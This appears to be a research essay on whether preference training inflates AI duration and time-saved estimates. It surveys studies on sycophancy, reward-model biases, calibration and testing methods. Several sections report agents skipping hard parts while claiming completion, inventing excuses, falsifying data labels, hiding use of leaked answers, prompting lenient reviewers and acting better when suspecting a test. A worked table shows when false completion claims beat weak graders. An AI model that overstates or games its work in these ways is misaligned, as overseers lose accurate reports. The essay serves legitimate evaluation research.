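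In the programming task, the reward was an automatic stand-in for a hurried evaluator and accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests, so the result doesn't depend on a taste for impressive language. The model learned to write code that passed easy checks and was harder to read. When answering questions, it learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could read the passage or run the code, yet training the models on human feedback still made the evaluators worse at spotting errors. A rater who reads "this would have taken you two weeks" has nothing comparable to check. In the study, though, evaluators approved whole answers based on the arguments for them, while a duration is usually one sentence in a summary about something else. The models also had only 7 billion parameters, and they and their training methods are now old.

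### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied example of how rewarding approval can make a model less truthful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the labels to predict which answer raters had picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points.

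Six points would correspond to a reward difference of about 0.24, more than twice the 0.1 in the worked case. So doubling an estimate requires a preference no larger than those researchers have found in real data. But the 6 points are for having or lacking a feature altogether, and doubling one number in an answer is a much smaller change.

Sharma and colleagues also compared convincing answers that endorsed a user's misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training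 must have contributed.

Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more sensible than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three human preference datasets and separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. They measured the preference for agreement as how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

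| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these differences modest, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% in the third. Modest preferences can still matter after optimisation, and in the worked case a 52.5% win rate was enough to double the estimate. Agreeable answers may also have won partly because they were better in other ways.

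The results also depended on the raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A preference for large time savings could also vary between groups of raters, so a developer can't assume that one company's data would produce the same bias as another's.

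The same researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as the judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised each value and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. When the researchers used 20 randomly chosen values instead, the effect went in both directions.

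A gap of 3 points is small, given that the researchers selected the instructions to produce one. It is hard to compare with a doubling of an estimate, because it refers to a share of answers rather than a change in a number. But the experiment gives reason to expect a smaller effect from real training than the ideal formula predicts, at least over a short run on a small model. It also shows that replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't automatically remove the problem. An instruction to reward summaries that "show the user the value of the work" could favour claims of large time savings without mentioning time.

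Even strong sycophancy wouldn't consistently lengthen estimates. A user who writes "this should be quick, right?" invites a short figure, and one who complains about a huge backlog invites a long one. Sycophancy would make estimates follow the user's own guess, much like the anchoring that Çalıklı and Alhamed tested with numbers in the prompt. It would cause a general upward bias only if users welcomed large figures more often than small ones.

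### What raters believe about durations

The worked case assumes that every doubling of the estimate earns the same reward, which can't be right for very large figures. Raters would not reward a claim that a search filter would have taken them nine years. It is more realistic to assume that raters have a rough idea of how long the job takes and mark an answer down more the further its figure is from that idea.

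Suppose the model's typical estimate is again 8 hours, but raters find 32 hours most convincing, and the reward falls by 0.05 times the square of the estimate's distance from that figure, measured in doublings. With the same variance and penalty as before, the typical estimate moves halfway (on the log scale) towards the raters' figure, to 16 hours. If raters find 2 hours most convincing, it falls to 4. Preference training would pull estimates towards what raters believe, and would improve them if raters' beliefs were more accurate than the model's estimates.

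People underestimate how long their own future tasks will take, but a rater usually judges somebody else's task. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) timed 116 people on a digital jigsaw puzzle and paid about 600 others to estimate how long the puzzle took or how people would do under various time limits. Workers with a 5-minute limit finished in 2.2 minutes on average, but the estimates for them averaged 3.5 minutes. Workers with a 15-minute limit took 2.8 minutes, but the estimates averaged 6.9. The estimators knew that the limits were random, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

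Goswami and Urminsky argue that a longer time limit makes a task seem bigger. If a stated duration has the same effect, a rater who reads "two weeks" may imagine a larger job instead of doubting the figure. Raters would then be less likely to notice exaggeration, because a higher estimate would also raise the figure they find convincing. However, a time limit isn't an estimate, and one short puzzle is weak evidence of how people think about software projects.

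Evidence suggests that people already expect AI to save more time than it does. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 2,691 participants in total, that used 24 simple tasks such as arithmetic, spell-checking and summarising a text. One group predicted how long each task would take with and without a chatbot, and other people then did the tasks.

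| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People expected AI to cut the time by 56%, but the actual saving was 8%. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, mainly because writing the prompt took so long. Experience with AI didn't correct the overestimate. Participants assigned to use it on two tasks were more inclined afterwards to think it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

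*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with 1,237 participants, suggests a reason. People predicted that AI would save them 68.5 seconds, but actual times did not differ overall. The tasks did feel easier with AI, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and people may mistake less effort for less time. A summary that overstates the time saved would match how the work felt, so a user or rater has little reason to mark it down.

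This supports the approval argument less than it first appears to. In both studies, people judged their unaided times well, and almost all of the error was in their estimates of the time with AI. "This would have taken you two weeks" is a claim about unaided time, so on small familiar tasks people might well notice an exaggerated figure, even while overlooking the minutes they spent writing prompts and reading answers. "This saved you three days" depends on both times, so their error is more likely to affect how they judge it.

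All the tasks in these studies took less than five minutes, and raters may do worse on long or unfamiliar work. They also often judge work they have never done. An AI judge wouldn't necessarily be a better check, because one that overestimates human effort twofold will rate a twofold exaggeration as about right.

### A figure that raters may overlook

Long durations can also put people off. Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the actual wait for a first answer lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. Announcing a long wait may have a similar effect on raters, which would push forecasts down. This objection is weak for claims about finished work, because the user doesn't have to wait for anything.

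A more serious possibility is that raters ignore the figure. They also have the code, the explanation and the tone of the summary to consider, so a sentence about time saved may not affect their choice. If they ignore it completely, there is no direct reward for a larger number, and any increase has to come from other features that accompany large estimates.

Even a real preference could be too weak for the reward model to learn. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52.5% preference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level takes about 3,100 comparisons in which one figure is double the other and everything else is equal. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, since most answers include no duration and those that do differ in many other ways. The reward model might then treat durations according to what it has generalised from other numbers and other boasts, which could favour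 large figures, small ones or neither.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the stated duration and measured what raters prefer, or tracked how duration estimates change during preference training. Chen and colleagues varied how the text appeared, Leng and colleagues varied confidence scores, and Kruger's participants judged poems and paintings. A developer could easily run the first comparison on a reward model by editing only the duration in thousands of existing answers and checking whether the scores change.

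## Overstated reports of finished work

After an agent has worked for hours, a person may read only its closing summary. If that summary affects the agent's reward in training, the agent can learn to describe its work favourably as well as to do it, and it could also learn to inflate its estimate of the time saved. There is good evidence that agents overstate their work, but most of that evidence concerns whether the work is finished, not how long a person would have needed to do it.

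### How a summary can earn credit

Suppose an agent has to make ten changes to a program and has made eight. If it tries the last two, it has a 50% chance of succeeding. The grader gives 1 point for a job that looks complete, 0.6 for an honest report that two changes are missing, and 0 if it catches a false claim that the job is finished. The table shows the average score for four strategies.

| Strategy | Grader catches 10% of false claims | Catches 25% | Catches 50% |
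|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report eight changes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stop and claim ten | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Try the last two and report honestly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Try the last two and claim ten regardless | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A false claim raises the agent's expected score whenever the grader catches fewer than 40% of such claims. With the two weaker graders, the best strategy is to work hard and then claim success whatever happens, so training would make the agent both more diligent and less honest. If the developer also penalises long runs, so that the agent loses 0.1 points for trying the last two changes, the best strategy with the weakest grader is to stop early and claim all ten.

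How often a grader catches an overstated report depends on what the grader looks at. Automatic tests catch a missing feature only if they cover it. A person with ten minutes might read the summary and open a few files. A model that receives only the summary can catch little beyond contradictions within it.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* built a small training environment, Word Chain, in which models learn to overstate the quality of their answers. The model plays a word game in which pairs of words must appear together in a common phrase, and a reward model judges the result. Models learn to stress how common their phrases are, even when they aren't, which misleads the reward model. They usually don't mention doing this in their written reasoning. The participant built in this weakness deliberately, so the environment shows that models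 can learn this behavior, but not how often ordinary training teaches it.

### Greenblatt's account

The LessWrong discussion was about *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post draws mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He often gave them large, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check, and left them to run for long periods without supervision. He expects fewer problems when someone works closely with the model on ordinary programming.

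On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then reported that it had finished. Its reports often listed many things it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and omitted or downplayed what was missing. The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious. Opus 4.6 did this less, though Greenblatt thinks that is mostly because it can handle more text before the problem appears.

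In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a set-up script for new machines printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done.

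When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the model sometimes gave "time constraints" that didn't exist as an excuse. Greenblatt found that the model could treat any hint of hurry in the instructions, or a budget, as a reason to stop. When he required the agent to state that it had thoroughly completed the task before it could exit, it sometimes made the statement even though it was untrue.

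Asking a second model to review the work helped, but the reviewers often believed the write-up. Some missed cheating even when their instructions described the exact kind to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' scores could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better. A developer who used such a reviewer as the grader in training would be rewarding persuasive write-ups.

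All of this comes from the experience of one researcher, who did not sample tasks at random or count how often most of the problems occurred. He chose work near the limit of what the models could do, where failures are most likely. His experience is good evidence that these failures happen, but weak evidence of how common they are in everyday use.

### His explanation and forecast

Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, where the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He suspects the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning, because graders of hard-to-check tasks reward work that only looks complete. The agent may also have learned to stop early because training penalised long runs or cut them off before they could finish. He expects the behaviour to come from a jumble of learned habits, helped along by motivated reasoning,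 rather than from a single coherent goal of looking good.

He labels this explanation speculative. He observed the finished models, not their training, and he is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if the developer fixed every grader. The explanation fits the finding that models skip the parts where failure would show, but so does the simpler explanation that those parts are harder.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both figures are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where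 even experts disagree about what a good result looks like.

### Whether the models know better

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. The distinction also matters for time estimates, because a model might write "two weeks" either to impress by exaggerating or because it has no idea how long the job takes.

Greenblatt's best evidence against simple inability is that the models often gave the right answer when he asked directly. When he asked Opus whether it had completed the full instructions, it would typically say at once that it hadn't. In another case, a model combining several solutions to a problem didn't clearly flag that one of them cheated, but said so immediately when he asked. But a direct question also tells the model what to look for, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it had the problem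 in mind when it wrote the summary.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, provides more direct evidence. Researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In some transcripts, the tool's output suggested that the model considered a caveat important but left it out of its response. If the translation is right, the model noticed at least some of the caveats it omitted. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens.

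In the LessWrong discussion, an AI company employee objected to the overall impression but didn't dispute the particular observations. The employee argued that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked and don't strategically cover them up. Greenblatt agreed about the admissions but was less sure about the rest. Another participant thought that many of the failures "straddle the boundary" between alignment and capability, and that companies have commercial reasons to fix them anyway.

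Wei Dai, another commenter, distinguished an AI that doesn't try very hard, because it cares more about appearing to succeed, from one that tries but makes innocent mistakes. He suggested that the second could be the more serious safety problem because it is harder to see. Thing of Things' *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, however, argues that much apparent incompetence comes from training that taught slightly wrong goals. Both explanations could apply to the same error, since a model that was never rewarded for finding its own mistakes might stay bad at finding them.

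### Agents that score their own work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to score their own work from 0 to 100. The agents had rebuilt programs from ProgramBench without seeing the benchmark's hidden tests, so the researchers could compare each score with the share of those tests the program passed.

| Model | When it received the question | Actual score | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
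| Opus 4.8 | With the task | 65.1% | About 20 points too high on average |
| GPT-5.5 | With the task | 60.5% | About 20 points too high on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | After finishing | 82.0% | Consistently too high |
| Opus 5 | After finishing | 96.8% | Usually more than 10 points too low |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave themselves high scores even for failed programs, and their self-scores had little correlation with the results. Sol gave some runs scores in the mid-90s when they had passed fewer than half of the tests. The agents were answering a direct question, so the tendency to admit problems when asked doesn't always hold. But a program that passes 65% of hidden tests may look finished to the agent that wrote it, so the agent could overrate it without trying to impress anyone.

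Opus 5's ratings may look modest partly because its programs were much better. A constant rating of 85 would be 20 points too high for Opus 4.8's average work and 12 points too low for Opus 5's. Opus 5 gave 86 to two programs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%. When a rebuild of the PHP programming language went badly, both Opus 5 and Sol rated their work at around 70, but the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Both lowered their ratings, but by far too little, which resembles the compression in models' time estimates.

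The timing and wording of the question could also matter. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were told from the start that they would have to score themselves, and the prompt asked them to judge "from your own sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. Opus 5 and Sol were asked separately afterwards, "How well did you do?", which might have implied that something was wrong. Sol still overrated itself, so asking afterwards doesn't prevent overrating in every model. A fair comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would still require asking both the same question at the same point.

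### A work time that three agents accepted

The same researchers examined logs from AI Village, a project that has had AI agents from different companies work together on computer tasks since April 2025. In one exchange, an agent said it had worked for "80+ minutes" when it had actually worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

The exaggeration was small, about 8%. The later agents' confirmation is more worrying, because they seem to have copied the number instead of checking it. Across the logs, agents that had seen another agent's estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where they hadn't. So three agents agreeing on a duration may be no better evidence than one agent's estimate.

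Copying could spread an inflated figure even if nothing rewarded inflation, and it would spread a figure that was too low just as easily. It could also mislead a developer who uses one model to check another's time claims, much as write-ups misled Greenblatt's reviewers.

### What the AI companies have measured

AI companies have published several measurements in 2026 of how honestly models report their work, and most show improvement. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over training episodes to find final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In environments shared by all the compared models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Across each model's full training mix, a less direct comparison, the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5.

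These rates are much lower than Greenblatt's account suggests. The classifier flagged Opus 4.6 in 0.59% of episodes, or about one in 170, yet he found misleading reports from the same model quite common on very hard tasks. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions. A summary that lists eight finished changes and omits two unfinished ones contradicts nothing, but it can mislead the reader just as much. Many training episodes are probably also easier than Greenblatt's tasks, or involve no failures or unfinished work that the model could conceal.

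A low rate of flagged lies is therefore weak evidence about what a model writes when its work contains a failure. Misleading summaries might be far more common in a test where every session contained a failure, such as a missing feature.

The fall from 0.59% to 0.18% is still some evidence that newer models write fewer clearly false reports. It modestly supports Greenblatt's forecast of improvement, though subtler omissions may be harder to fix.

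In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did. But its scores for important omissions and for failing to disclose bad or lazy work were broadly similar to those of other recent models. Those two problems are closer to what Greenblatt complained about.

Anthropic also gave models coding tasks whose files contained the solution. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That was lower than Opus 5's rate and slightly higher than Opus 4.8's, though the difference from Opus 4.8 could be chance. A user who wasn't told would think the model had solved the problem itself, and might credit it with hours of work that nobody had needed to do.

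OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last step and had each model redo that step with simulated tools. A monitor then checked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

The monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for Sol, a 30% reduction. OpenAI lists overclaiming success and overstating confidence as typical low-severity misbehaviour, and flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both fell. But the total includes other faults, so overclaiming alone may have fallen by more or less than 30%. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and may have behaved better for that reason.

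Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a larger change in a simulated research task. Astra, the newer model, falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims or did not correct them when a person questioned it. Apollo cautioned that Astra often suspected it was being tested, so the low rate is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

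### Whether the same incentive reaches time claims

None of these measurements covers claims about how long the work would have taken a person. A summary could accurately list the missing features and still contain the claim "this saved you three days" when the job would have taken a person an afternoon.

The incentive is also less direct for time claims. In the ten-change example, saying "all ten are done" affects the score because the grader rewards completing all ten changes. The grader, like a human rater, may ignore a figure for time saved.

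A model that has learned to make its work look good could still exaggerate durations, even if no grader ever rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use environments had accidentally rewarded models for guessing passwords at a login screen, and that the models also did this in environments without the flaw. About half of its computer-use environments either encouraged some kind of cheating or left room for it. Mistaken rewards in real training can therefore affect behaviour elsewhere, but going from false claims of completion to exaggerated hours is a larger step than continuing to guess passwords in a new environment.

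Anthropic's training records also show that, at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its long agentic coding episodes, even though the prompts hadn't mentioned one. The rate barely rose during training, and Anthropic believes that most of these episodes involved no attempt to exploit the grader. A model that thinks about how its work will be graded could make that work sound impressive, but no one has reported that models inflate durations for this purpose.

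In the closest case, a user in the LessWrong discussion described how Opus 4.6 would identify the proper fix for a problem, say that it would take too long, and apply a quick patch instead. When the user insisted on the proper fix, the model usually finished it in less time than the patch had taken. Apparent-success-seeking would lead a model to inflate its forecasts when that justifies doing less work. But agents also overestimate their runtime when the estimate doesn't excuse them from any work, so Opus may have believed its forecast.

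Training with better grading could make models much more honest about unfinished work without stopping them from exaggerating how much time they save. Another participant in the discussion suggested that developers could judge some hard-to-check work months later, once its consequences are known. A delayed check could show that a refactor was incomplete or that a plan failed, but not how long a person would have needed, because nobody did the job by hand.

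GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags for deception than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its runtime forecasts were less inflated. Much of the difference in forecast accuracy seems to come from Astra's longer runs rather than from greater honesty.

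## How to test whether training raises the estimates

Preference training can lengthen a model's estimates only if something in the training favours larger figures and the model learns to give them. Researchers could check these two steps with four fairly simple tests. They could compare a model's estimates at successive stages of training to see when the estimates rise. They could edit the duration in an answer to see whether a reward model scores the larger figure higher, and show the same edits to human raters to see which figure they prefer. They could also ask the model for the same estimate in a summary for the user and in a plain data record, to see whether users get larger figures.

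### Estimates at successive stages of training

A checkpoint test gives the same tasks to copies of a model, called checkpoints, that developers saved at the end of each training stage. The wording, the reference person, any example durations and the amount of reasoning before the answer should stay the same. The amount of reasoning matters because, in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it reasoned but very informative confidence afterwards.

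Suppose the bias factor for human effort is 1.4 after the model has learned to imitate good answers and 2.1 after preference training, so it has risen by a factor of 1.5. The actual times are the same for both checkpoints, so they cancel:

bias factor after ÷ bias factor before = geometric mean of (estimate after ÷ estimate before)

A tester can detect a rise without timing anybody, by comparing a model's estimates for the same tasks before and after training. The tester needs measured times only to find out whether the rise makes the estimates worse. If the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one typically varies by a factor of two between tasks, 200 tasks would be enough to measure the average rise to within about 10%. Estimates of an agent's own runtime are harder to test, because each checkpoint may take a different amount of time and has to be timed separately.

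If the model already overestimates when it has only learned to predict text, preference training can't be the original cause. If its estimates rise during the imitation stage, that suggests the example answers are raising them. The approval hypothesis predicts a rise during preference training, but such a rise could also come from more thorough plans that would take longer. If the estimates don't rise at that step, approval probably isn't inflating them in that model.

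Estimates can also rise because training makes a model's answers less varied. Suppose a model answers "8 hours" half the time, "4 hours" 30% of the time and "2 hours" 20% of the time, which gives a geometric mean of 4.9 hours. If training simply makes it always give its most common answer, the mean rises to 8 hours, even though nothing rewarded larger estimates. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported a similar effect on confidence. A preference-trained model looked very miscalibrated, but raising its temperature, a setting that makes its choices more varied, largely fixed the problem. Testers should therefore sample many answers per task and compare both the mean and the most common answer before and after training.

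### What checkpoints have shown about confidence

Researchers have run this kind of comparison on confidence many times. The best-known early example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which looked at the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training (all the training after text prediction), these probabilities generally matched how often the model was right, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, the average gap was 7.4 points.

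That result may not carry over to durations, which a model states in its written answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated numerical confidence was substantially better calibrated than its underlying probabilities.

Open models now allow comparisons between individual training stages. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 22,267 factual questions at each stage. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. Tülu's preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

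| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After imitation | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

Confident errors quadrupled during imitation training, before the model saw any preferences, and then more than doubled during preference training (DPO). Someone who compared only the original and final models would have attributed too much of the increase to preference training. The sizes of these changes are less certain than their direction, because the paper's tables give between 63 and 186 confident errors for the same untuned Mistral 7B model.

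In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in three versions of Mistral 7B. They sampled 50 answers per question and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that agreed. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the imitation version and the original were better calibrated. The two studies' results match for DPO but differ for imitation training, so a test of time estimates should cover several families of models.

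Post-training also doesn't push every judgement in the same direction. Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that post-training made models worse on average at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but corrected some models' poor judgements of whether negated statements were true. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the authorship judgements changed during the imitation stage. The confidence results are a good reason to run the test on durations, but weak evidence of what the result would be.

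### Changing only the duration

A reward model can score any text, so a tester can change one number in an answer and see whether the score changes. Suppose a tester collects 200 answers that each state one duration. Half summarize finished work, with a sentence like "this would have taken you 8 hours", and half are plans, with a sentence like "this will take 8 hours". The tester makes one copy of each answer with the duration halved and another with it doubled, changes nothing else, and scores all three versions.

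Here are invented results, with scores in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Answers | Halved minus original | Doubled minus original | Doubled minus halved, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| 100 with "would have taken you" | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| 100 with "will take" | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.02) |

The differences within each group of 100 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the interval for the summaries is

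0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √100 = 0.16 ± 0.10

The reward model scores answers higher when they give long durations for finished work or short durations for future work. These two effects cancel across all 200 answers, so a tester who pooled the answers would miss both.

The doubled figure is two doublings above the halved one, so the summaries gain 0.08 per doubling, equivalent to raters picking the larger figure 52% of the time. In the earlier worked case, with its idealised training and illustrative penalty, that gain would raise a typical 8-hour estimate to about 14 hours, or to roughly 10 and 20 hours at the ends of the interval. The plans lose 0.06 per doubling, which would cut an 8-hour forecast to just over 5 hours.

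If the scores don't change, the reward model doesn't directly reward longer or shorter estimates, though training could still raise them indirectly. If halving and doubling both lower the score, the reward model gives its highest scores to estimates somewhere in between, and training would move estimates towards that range.

A sample of 200 is enough here because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Reward models use different scales, so a tester comparing several should divide each model's score difference by how much its scores usually vary between answers to the same request.

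### Length, wording and plausibility

Changing a duration can easily change other features of the answer. Doubling "30 minutes" to "1 hour" changes the unit and shortens the text. Halving 3 hours gives 1.5, which looks more precise. Figures like 4 or 8 hours are safer starting points because halving or doubling them gives another round number in the same unit. If the answer breaks the total down into steps, the steps' durations have to change too, or the edited version will contradict itself.

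The direction of a length effect is hard to predict. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing correct answers of about 170 words with padded versions of about 480. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the bias towards long answers.

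Hedging matters even more. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. A comparison of "8 hours" with "perhaps 16 hours" would therefore mostly measure the effect of "perhaps". Another control is to double a number unrelated to the amount of work, such as a ticket number. If the score rises as much as it does for durations, the reward model may simply give higher scores to larger numbers.

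To control for plausibility, the tester can use tasks with measured times and make the original figure correct. The halved and doubled figures are then wrong by the same factor, so a reward model that rewards only accuracy should score both lower by about the same amount. If it scores only the halved figure lower, it may favor longer durations, or it may overestimate how long tasks take. Adding versions with four and eight times the correct figure would help separate these explanations. The score should peak and then fall if the model overestimates task times, but keep rising if it favors longer durations.

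Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why comparing the scores of existing answers with long and short durations, without editing them, can mislead. Answers that differ in one respect usually differ in others, and the comparison picks up all of them. Having a language model rewrite the answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may also fix typos or tidy the formatting, so they rewrite twice. To measure the effect of adding a time claim, a tester would have the model add one to an answer without it, then remove it again, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both have had their typos fixed, so that effect cancels out.

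The stray changes cancel only if lengthening and shortening an estimate produce the same ones. They may differ for durations, because a model asked to lengthen an estimate could add a reason for it, such as extra testing, and a model asked to shorten one could drop the reason. Where only the number needs to change, find-and-replace is better.

### Earlier studies of edited answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for the full design because it tested reward models, AI judges and people on the same edited pairs. The researchers used the double-rewriting method to exaggerate one of five features in each answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They tested four reward models and three AI judges on 100 questions per feature, and collected three human judgements for each pair.

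The models preferred the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This figure overstates the models' bias, because when people are nearly indifferent between two versions, the majority of three votes is close to random, and even an unbiased model will often disagree with it. The gap between how often people and models prefer the exaggerated version is more informative, and it was large for jargon and vagueness.

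Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models preferred jargon much more strongly. If raters slightly prefer answers that claim larger time savings, a reward model could exaggerate that preference too, so looking only at raters' choices might understate how strongly training rewards such claims.

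Hedged answers show a similar gap between reward model scores and human preferences. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that an older reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data used to train that model, raters picked hedged texts only 8% less often than confident ones.

An edited-pair study can't show by itself that a bias reaches the finished model. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this, and the training method and the starting model could both weaken the effect. A positive result would be much more convincing if estimates also rose across the same developer's checkpoints during preference training.

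### Showing the same edits to people

Human raters can judge the same halved and doubled answers. The tester tells half the raters how long the task took, for example "an experienced engineer took 8 hours to do this without AI", to find out whether any preference for the larger figure comes from not knowing the actual time. Everything else stays the same, including the instruction to pick the better answer overall.

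If only raters who don't see the measured time prefer the doubled figure, preference training could inflate estimates, and showing raters the time would be a plausible remedy. If both groups prefer the doubled figure, they may like hearing that they saved a lot of time even when they know it isn't true, and showing them the measured time won't help. If neither group has a preference but the reward model scores the doubled figure higher, the model learned to do so from something other than these choices.

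The two groups of raters have to be different people, because raters who see a few measured times would probably judge later durations differently, even with no time in front of them. Feedback had a similar effect in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where participants answered hard trivia questions with an AI's help and were told after each round how their decision had turned out. When the AI's wording matched its accuracy, they learned almost perfectly, within about 20 rounds, to trust confident answers and look up hedged ones.

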